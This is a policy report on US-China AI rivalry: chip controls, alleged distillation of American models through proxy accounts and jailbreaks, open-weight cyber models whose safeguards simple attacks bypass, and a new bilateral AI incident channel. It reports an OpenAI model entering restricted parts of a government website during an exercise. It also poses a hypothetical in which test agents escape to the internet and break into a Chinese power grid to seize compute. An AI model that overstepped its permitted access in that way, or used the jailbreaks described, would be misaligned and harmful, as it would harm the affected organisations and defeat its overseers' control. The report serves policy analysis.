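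Estimates of production show a wider gap. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and supports the controls, calculated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips would supply about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Other estimates of Huawei's output vary considerably, but even the higher ones leave it far behind Nvidia. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output.

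Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less computing power in training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote huge computing resources to research while his team used most of its own to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. These people had little to gain from praising American policy, so their statements are some of the best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers.

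The gap between the models is much smaller. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and that summer Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leaders. Chinese developers have found ways to train with fewer chips, and have also used stockpiled, smuggled and rented ones. American officials say distillation has helped them too.

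Even when two countries have equally good AI models, the one with more chips can run more experiments, serve more users and have more agents working at once, on tasks such as writing software or searching networks for flaws. The controls have probably limited China's capacity to do these things more than they have limited the quality of its best models.

### Whether controls buy time or speed self-reliance

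Supporters of the controls argue that each year of delay extends American companies' lead and gives the government time to protect networks and weapons systems. The estimates of Huawei's output support their case. If Huawei can already sell every chip that SMIC can make, letting China buy H200s adds to the country's total supply of chips without reducing Huawei's sales.

As head of Nvidia, Huang argued the opposite. In May 2025 he called the controls "a failure", saying that they had spurred on Chinese competitors and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but the effect he described is real. A Chinese developer that cannot count on American supplies has to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, which makes those chips more useful to the next developer. Huawei also earns revenue that it can spend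 on better designs.

But China wanted its own chips long before the 2022 controls. It set up its first national semiconductor fund in 2014 and made domestic chips a goal of its industrial policy the next year. The controls made this effort more urgent and, above all, gave Chinese chipmakers more customers. Beijing's orders to avoid Nvidia suggest that it would have protected Huawei to some extent even if Washington had not restricted sales.

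China has also been slower to replace American chips than the self-reliance argument implies. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. It kept Huawei's chips for running the model, which is easier.

Whether the controls hold China back or strengthen its chip industry depends on how long manufacturing capacity remains China's main constraint. While SMIC lacks advanced machines and memory is scarce, extra demand for Chinese chips cannot raise output much, and the controls do delay China. If China solves those problems around 2030, its chipmakers will have loyal customers and mature software that they might not have had without the controls. American policy since January 2026 has weakened the delaying effect without removing China's incentive to develop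 its own chips. H200 sales relieve some of the shortage, but the United States has banned, permitted and taxed Nvidia's chips within a single year, so the Chinese government has little reason to rely on them.

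## Distillation, open weights and limits on access to models

A Chinese developer that is short of chips can save some of the work of training a model by having it learn from a stronger American model's answers. The US government has accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Several of them also publish the weights of their own models, so anyone with suitable computers can use them, including criminals and American companies.

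### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers or task demonstrations from a strong "teacher" model. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, discards the poor responses and trains the student to reproduce the rest. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so an ordinary customer account is enough.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which AsiaOne carried. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The team paid for each answer once and could reuse it as often as it liked.

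Distillation weakens the chip controls but does not make them ineffective. A student model can cheaply learn selected skills from a teacher model, but it does not gain all of the teacher's abilities, and training it still takes computing power.

Distillation is legal in itself, and developers around the world use it. In their terms, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing models. The dispute is therefore mostly about how Chinese companies obtained the output and whether breaking those terms amounts to theft.

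### Why developers struggle to stop it

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Defense One (2026) puts the number of accounts at roughly 24,000. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a single account might not look suspicious.

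The requests also come through intermediaries. thenote.app's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a summary of the American agencies' September advisory, describes a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. Chinese companies also gain access through cloud providers and firms that resell many models through one service, so the American developer may see only the reseller.

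A developer could check customers' identities more strictly, limit how much they use a model or show them less of its reasoning. But each step would make the product worse for honest customers, who pay for the same detailed answers that a distiller wants. Blocking an account also doesn't recover the answers a distiller has already collected.

### The American accusations

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo called *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models, but named no companies. According to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026), he said the government would share more information with developers, help them detect distillation, and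 work with industry on how to hold offenders accountable. According to a Lawfare article, the memo was unlikely to worry Chinese developers much.

Congress was considering stronger measures. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

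Kratsios made a more specific accusation on 22 July, when he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)). Customers had access to Fable 5 for only three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers late in training, when developers often teach a model to work as an agent, but it could hardly have used them for most of K3's development.

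On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from American models since late 2024. Their advisory listed the models each company had targeted and described how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. An advisory warns industry and carries no penalty for the companies it names.

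### The Chinese reply and distillation's share in China's progress

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", as PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reports. When US Commerce Department officials raised the issue privately in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the accusations as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models.

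The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. CyberScoop reports that the American agencies' September advisory called it the core of the companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Kimi K3*, an article in the technical newsletter Interconnects, likewise attributes the Kimi K3 model's success to good work on data, algorithms and architecture.

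Nobody outside the companies can measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress, but Kratsios suggested a possible test in April. He argued that companies relying on distillation would struggle to keep up as American developers got better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). So far the gap has not widened. By the count in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when Moonshot published its weights, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. This is weak evidence against the American view, because detection may not have improved much in those months. The documents Reuters reviewed show that distillation has become routine in Chinese industry. It has very probably saved Chinese developers time and money, but it has not been proven to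 be the main cause of their progress.

### Why open weights matter for security

The developer of a closed model can change it, block a user or switch the service off. Once a model's weights are public, neither the developer nor any government can do any of this with the copies people have downloaded, and users can run those copies without the developer's recommended filters.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 made this a practical problem in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known software flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Z.ai's own tests of whether models could write working attacks, only those two American models did better.

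Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. Baptista and Chen report that the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but an earlier outside test found a similar weakness in the previous model, GLM-5.2. The nonprofit SaferAI gave it a set of tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight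 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### American tests and limits

CAISI, the US government's civilian testing centre, has examined several Chinese models after their release. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. In July 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, some weeks after the weights were released. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, does not need American permission to publish them, so CAISI can warn users but cannot prevent a release.

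In July the Trump administration defended open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting the open models that American businesses use. By September Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which does not say what the ban would have covered. No general federal ban on using Chinese open-weight models was known as of early December.

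Texas, New York and Virginia imposed narrower limits in early 2025, when they barred the DeepSeek app from state government devices. The app sends users' data to a company in China. The bans address that risk, which does not arise when a downloaded model runs on a computer with no outside connection. Z.ai has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, but the listing does not stop Americans from downloading its models.

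A wider ban would do little against hackers, who would ignore it. It would mainly affect American companies that obey the law, and they would have to use a weaker substitute. Raschka calculates that on 3 December Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the leading closed models, roughly three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Limits on foreign access to Chinese models

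China's government can also use export controls to keep AI technology in the country. In 2020 it added some AI technologies, including those behind personalised recommendations, to its list of exports that need a licence. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, complied with export control law.

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, despite any limits that Beijing has discussed for its best models. A ban on publishing future weights would keep new Chinese models from foreign hackers and competitors. But China would lose much of the influence it gains from giving capable models away, and the ban would not affect models already on the internet.

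### How long a head start defenders get

When a closed model becomes much better at hacking, defenders with early access can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have an open-weight model of similar skill. On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag the best closed models in hacking skill by six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored about the same on an index of hacking skill as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

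Suppose defenders also get a new closed model 30 days before its public release, the longest access period in Executive Order 14409. Adding that month to the lag gives them a head start of seven to eight months.

This sum depends on several assumptions:

- Defenders use the model from the first day. Under the order, the government gets the first 30 days and companies come later, so most defenders would have less time.
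- Attackers cannot misuse the closed model in the meantime, through jailbreaks or resold access.
- The early access does not delay the public release. If it does, and Chinese developers work independently, their next model arrives on the same date as before and defenders gain no extra month.
- The lag stays at six to seven months.

Distillation could make the last assumption wrong. Once a closed model is on public sale, a Chinese developer can collect its answers and use them to copy some of its skills sooner than it could have developed them alone. Nobody has measured how much time this saves. If it cut the lag by two months, to take an illustrative figure, the defenders' head start would fall to five or six months. Distillation cannot easily shorten the 30 days, because the new model is not yet on sale during that time.

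| Case | Early access | Lag after public release | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's lag for hacking skill | 1 month | 6–7 months | 7–8 months |
| The same, if early access delays the release and Chinese developers work independently | 1 month | 5–6 months | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI's lag, if further distillation saves two months | 1 month | 4–5 months | 5–6 months |
| Raschka's general lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 month | About 3 months | About 4 months |

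The two-month saving is an assumption about future models. Z.ai is one of the six companies named in the advisory, so Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 may already include the effect of past distillation.

A two-month change in the lag between open-weight and frontier models would not be unusual. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models six to ten months behind in hacking skill through most of 2025, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind. Distillation may have helped shorten the lag, but so may better training methods or more chips.

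Raschka's shorter lag is a different measure, the time since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Epoch AI looked only at hacking, and at a different model. Open models can be close behind closed ones on average but much further behind in one skill. In September, for example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. Closed models also refuse many hacking requests, so distillers may have fewer useful examples to copy.

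The lag also depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and its lag grew by a day each day after that. The model came out after Epoch AI's October estimate, so the lag in hacking may have shrunk since then. The hacking figure is the better guide for planning network defence, but seven to eight months is probably towards the optimistic end.

The gap was shorter in the only real case so far. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, less than five months later. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 similarly capable of building complete attacks, although it may not match Mythos Preview at everything.

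Even a long head start helps only if repairs reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model used them to identify the flaws and build attacks that could read files and steal passwords from anyone who opened a malicious page. It succeeded against six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders who find a flaw early can therefore help attackers exploit it if they publish the repair too long before users receive it.

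### The arguments for open release and for limits

Z.ai argues that open-source software developers and small security teams should have advanced cyber-defence tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control such tools. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, since Hugging Face's staff needed GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack. Users who have downloaded a model also keep it if a government or supplier later decides to withdraw access, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access overnight in June.

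American supporters make a similar case about uses unrelated to hacking. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, points to a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and to East African farmers who diagnose crop disease on a phone without a signal. Many such projects need only small models, which add little to the danger from skilled attackers.

The case for limits is strongest for the few models near the frontier in hacking or biology. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when GLM-5.3 came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, so they would benefit commercially from limits on open ones. But TC260, China's standards committee, has also warned about criminal misuse of open models.

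Z.ai's two-week delay was a compromise between these positions, giving selected defenders some time with the model before everyone could have it. The delay was too short to do much good because many organisations take more than a month to fix even flaws that attackers are already using. A longer delay for the few open models with exceptional hacking skill would give defenders more time without restricting the many weaker models that people use for other work. It would help much less if another developer published an equally capable model in the meantime.

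## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Neither government has published rules for the channel. The two governments also promised to hold another round of talks in November, but as of early December no public report had confirmed that it took place.

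### From Geneva to Beijing

Biden and Xi first agreed on official AI talks in November 2023, when they met near San Francisco. Their delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. The two sides announced no second round.

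The two sides also had different reasons for attending. According to Geopolitechs, China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had seen earlier talks on climate change. The Americans wanted to discuss AI safety and national security in particular. China could therefore value a meeting that settled nothing, while the Americans had less reason to arrange another.

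At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting, but neither offered the other a way to verify compliance. The commitment is clear, but it does not cover the software that detects incoming missiles or recommends targets. A president with only minutes to decide would depend heavily on both kinds of software.

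The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from hackers and criminal groups, according to Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, but he did not describe a protocol.

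The two governments spent most of the summer planning the talks. Reuters reported on 21 July that they were preparing the first official AI talks under Trump. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators suspected Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. China had just signed up 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, as AI partners at a conference in Shanghai.

### The New York talks and the Washington summit

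The weeks before the talks were tense. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Bessent, who was about to lead the American delegation, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy, in New York on 20 September. They spent much of the day on tariffs and trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end, despite its headline. Four days later China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*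 (2026).

Bessent also told journalists that the dialogue now existed and might meet again in two months. He said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

Trump and Xi approved both ideas during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. Xi told Trump that they could continue the AI dialogue and guard together against its misuse. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the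 summit, but analysts saw some value in new working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

### How the two September texts differ

The leaders signed no joint text on AI. The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council, its cabinet, published its own account on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

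| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The sides agree "on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

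Each government names its own country first, which is normal diplomatic practice and doesn't affect the substance. The other differences are small but could cause some trouble.

The White House describes the dialogue as already existing, as Bessent did after New York. The Chinese wording could mean that it has yet to be established. However, both governments refer to a "next" exchange, so both apparently count New York as the first.

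The White House's date was also "by November" while China's was "in November", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording. That wording gave officials more freedom over the date but made it harder to tell whether they had kept it. If they held no session before December, they missed both dates.

The largest difference is the name. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has proposed replacing it with "super intelligence". The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). No Chinese statement supports this. The State Council used "AI" throughout its summary. Foreign Minister Wang Yi still used "AI" a month later (Xinhua, 2026, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*), as did Xi in Shenzhen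 in November. The Chinese side probably let the Americans use their own name for the talks.

The different names need not affect what the talks cover, since the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but they could cause confusion in an emergency. To most researchers, in both Chinese and English, the term means a system far beyond human ability. An official in Beijing who received an urgent message about an "SI incident" might think something much worse had happened than an AI company losing track of a test. Agreeing on a short glossary in advance would prevent this misunderstanding.

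The State Council's list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also includes a separate promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Neither government has explained how this military line would connect to the one for AI incidents, although an incident involving an AI agent inside a military network could require both.

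### What is public about the incident channel

Journalists have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Officials have described it only in general terms, mostly in remarks by Bessent. The table is based on those remarks, the September texts and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| Question | Public answer | Still unknown |
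|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | A "serious" incident involving a country's own models | Any threshold, list of events or example |
| Who sends and receives it? | The two governments | Which agencies, which staff and whether someone is always on duty |
| How fast must it go? | Promptly | Any deadline, and when the clock starts |
| What must it contain? | None | Everything |
| What follows? | None | Whether the receiver must reply, and whether the sender must stop the model or share records |
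| Is the channel open? | Both governments have agreed to establish it | An opening date |

The hardest part to settle is which events should trigger a notification. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963. It was a teleprinter link, not a red telephone, so each side had a written message to translate and think about. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of certain events, such as an unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. That worked as a trigger because there are few nuclear weapons and governments own all of them.

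AI incidents are more common and much harder to recognise. An agent that breaks into a server can leave the same traces as a human hacker, and the agent usually belongs to a private company. The incidents of 2026 also varied widely in severity. Besides the break-ins at other companies, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. It is unclear whether Washington would now have to send a warning if a similar incident involved a Chinese ministry's website.

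With a low threshold, governments would have to send many messages, each disclosing to a rival a failure at one of their best laboratories, and they would soon be tempted to stop. A high threshold based on deaths or large financial losses would have the same weakness as the American state laws, under which the Hugging Face break-in was probably not reportable. It would be better to name a few kinds of event that call for a warning even when nobody is hurt. An obvious candidate is an agent that has left its developer's control and entered a system in the other country.

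Open-weight models would also be hard to cover. Bessent described warnings about a country's own models, which fits a closed model that runs on its developer's servers. But if a criminal in Brazil downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and uses it to attack an American hospital, the model's developer, Moonshot, has no control over that copy, and the Chinese government may learn of the attack only from the news. A duty to warn about such cases would be impossible to fulfil, but without one the channel would miss many of the attacks that American officials worry about most.

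Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named contacts, a shared way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche similarly warns that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

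### One incident, step by step

Suppose an American developer is testing how well its AI agents can hack. On Friday 15 January 2027, some of them reach the internet and enter the network of an electricity company in eastern China, looking for computing power to finish their task. When the company discovers them at 9 a.m. on Saturday, Beijing time (8 p.m. on Friday in Washington), part of its control system has stopped working.

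The Chinese side learns of the problem first. Under the reporting rules in force since November 2025, the company has until 10 a.m. to tell its regulator and the police. If the case is in the most serious category, the regulator has until 10.30 to alert the CAC and the police ministry. Within 90 minutes, officials in Beijing know that someone has attacked the power supply from American internet addresses.

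Washington may still not know about the incident, because the developer has no federal duty to report it and may have no state duty either. The developer may not even have noticed it. OpenAI's staff did not link their own agents to the Hugging Face break-in until four days after Hugging Face had announced it. A channel that carries only warnings from the country whose model is at fault would therefore carry nothing during the hours when a warning matters most.

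In this case the channel would be more useful for asking questions. A Chinese official could write that agents with certain technical traits had entered a power company's network, and ask whether they came from an American test. The September texts don't rule out such a message, but nobody has announced which American office would receive it at 9.30 on a Friday night. The American official would then have to find the right developer, probably by telephoning several, because the government has no general power to inspect developers' records.

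Suppose that takes five hours. The developer finds the runs and stops them, and the Americans must then decide what to tell Beijing. A full log would help the power company repair its systems, but it would also reveal how a frontier model attacks infrastructure. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested that cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. In this case, the message might include the addresses the agents used, the accounts they created and the minute the developer shut the agents down.

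Officials in Beijing then have to decide whether to believe it. They have accused the NSA of spying on China's national time centre, and a spy agency caught inside a power company would also call it an accident. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments this distrustful could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. The message could contain details that Chinese engineers can check themselves, such as whether the intruders stopped their activity at the stated minute, although it could not prove that the break-in was an accident. Being able to share such details is the best argument for having the channel, but they have to arrive quickly, because a true account that arrives three days later looks much more like an excuse.

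If a Chinese developer ran the same test, different problems would arise. The chatbot filing rules do not cover models that companies use internally, so the regulator might not know the model existed. An American power company would have to report such a disruption to the Department of Energy within hours, but nobody has said how that report would reach whoever staffs the channel. If the agents had used an unpublished software flaw, Chinese law would bar the developer from sending the details to American officials. The warning would have to go through the Chinese government, so the missing contact points would matter even more.

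After either incident, the two governments would still have to settle who would pay for the damage, whether the developer would have to suspend its tests, and whether the injured country would hold off on retaliating while the facts were unclear. They have not discussed these questions in public. The last would be the most valuable to agree on in advance. Even a promise to wait a day or so and ask the other government before acting would help.

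### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had filed its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. The meeting was outwardly warm, with a brief hug, but chip and export-control disputes remained open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

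The main AI news came a day later, and only from the US side. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which he counted among the trip's major achievements. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he also said that the technology should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement.

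The Chinese account does not confirm this. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report attributes those words to Xi alone, as a call for future work, and does not mention military decisions. Bessent's version is therefore not a commitment that both governments have made publicly, although Xi's general phrase could include weapons and China may have deliberately left out a private understanding. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons carries more weight because both sides published it.

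Bessent's own wording also varies, referring at one point to "any" military decision and at another only to "major" ones. A rule about any decision would cover the thousands of small ones an army makes each day, many of which software already handles, such as which radar signal to follow. If the rule covered only major operations, a drone could choose and attack a truck without a human approving that strike, provided that a general had approved the campaign.

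"Involved" is also vague. A person might approve each strike, watch a screen with the power to cancel, or set the target types in advance and then leave. Fast missiles give people only seconds to react, so armed forces often let missile defences fire automatically once someone has switched them on. Neither Bessent nor the Chinese side has said whether the understanding covers such systems, or cyber operations by AI agents. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work in practice.

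Two days after Shenzhen, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start work on rules for autonomous weapons, and they may have to define the same words. Until then, the understanding is a political signal. It is somewhat useful because an officer in either country who wants to keep people in charge of targeting can now cite a president, but neither country could show that the other had broken it.

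### The missing November exchange and the Miami summit

On 10 November, in a speech in New York, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He linked this work to the Shenzhen meeting, which he said would advance the dialogue. China had not listed these subjects in its own summary. On 17 November, the eve of the Shenzhen summit, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the November exchange.

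Judging by the public evidence, the promised exchange on AI either did not take place in the form announced or left no result that either side wanted to publish. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and officials could count that conversation as the exchange, but that would be generous. Two presidents who also had Taiwan, trade and drugs on their agenda could not have compared testing methods. Neither government's account of the day mentions a working session on AI, though officials may have met without announcing it.

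Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that the final decision on tariff cuts, covering about $30 billion of goods from each country, and the future of the tariff truce both appear to depend on that meeting. Neither government has announced an AI item for Miami, but the two agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call a relationship of "strategic stability". China's Foreign Ministry considers the AI dialogue part of that relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The plan would be a natural place to name contact points for the incident channel and set a date for the next talks.

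### Why earlier talks achieved little

People who have studied the 2024 Geneva meeting often blame its shortcomings on the make-up of the delegations. The American team came from technology and security offices, while diplomats led the Chinese team. Brookings contributors MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts.

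The new format has fixed the difference in rank. Bessent and He both have direct access to their presidents and have negotiated with each other for more than a year. But the talks still lack technical expertise. Both men are economic officials, and neither government has named a specialist in AI testing to its team. The people who could share findings on sandbox escapes work at CAISI and the NSA in the United States, and at the CAC's technical centre and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in China. Neither they nor the developers have an announced role, although a developer would be the first to know about most incidents.

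Weak institutions are a deeper problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that a dialogue needs agencies that can test models, define thresholds, balance economic and security interests, and authorise the next step. Without them, it says, the leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process". That describes the position in December fairly well, since the governments have agreed on a channel but no public body in either country has the task of deciding when to use it.

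The United States has given the Treasury more and more of this work. Besides leading the dialogue, the Treasury has a role in the model review, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and the November chip rule. A single department that sees all of these could respond quickly to a Chinese message. But in June critics doubted that the Treasury knew enough to lead on AI risk, and it has taken on more since. In China, the CAC receives reports of cyberattacks, but a vice-premier for the economy leads the talks, so a warning would have to pass between two parts of the government.

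Distrust also makes each side doubt the other's reasons for talking. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China regards the American "zero sum" approach as the main problem, and that the talks will become substantive only once the two sides trust each other. American officials believe that Chinese companies copied the best American models with Beijing's knowledge, so they could suspect China of using an exchange on how to test models to learn how to build better ones.

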